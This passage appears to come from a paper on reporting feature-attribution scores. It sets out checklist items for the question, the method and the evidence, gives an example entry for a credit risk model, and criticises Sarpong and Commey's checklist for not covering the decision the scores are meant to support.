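| The question | The model and the output to explain; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
| The method | The value function; the path or the way of sampling coalitions; the axioms that hold; the number of samples and the random error |
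| The evidence | The results of randomisation tests; measures of faithfulness and stability; known weaknesses that apply |

The entry for a credit risk model with 14 features records that the scores are exact, use interventional averages over 1,000 reference rows, and may understate the joint effect of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of 0.71. Another researcher could reproduce the scores from such an entry and see which objections apply.

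Sarpong and Commey's proposed checklist leaves out something important. Its first group of items is about the question, but none covers what decision the scores are meant to support. A bank could complete all ten items and still give a customer a score like x1's 1.25, which doesn't answer the customer's question of whether a small change would make a difference.
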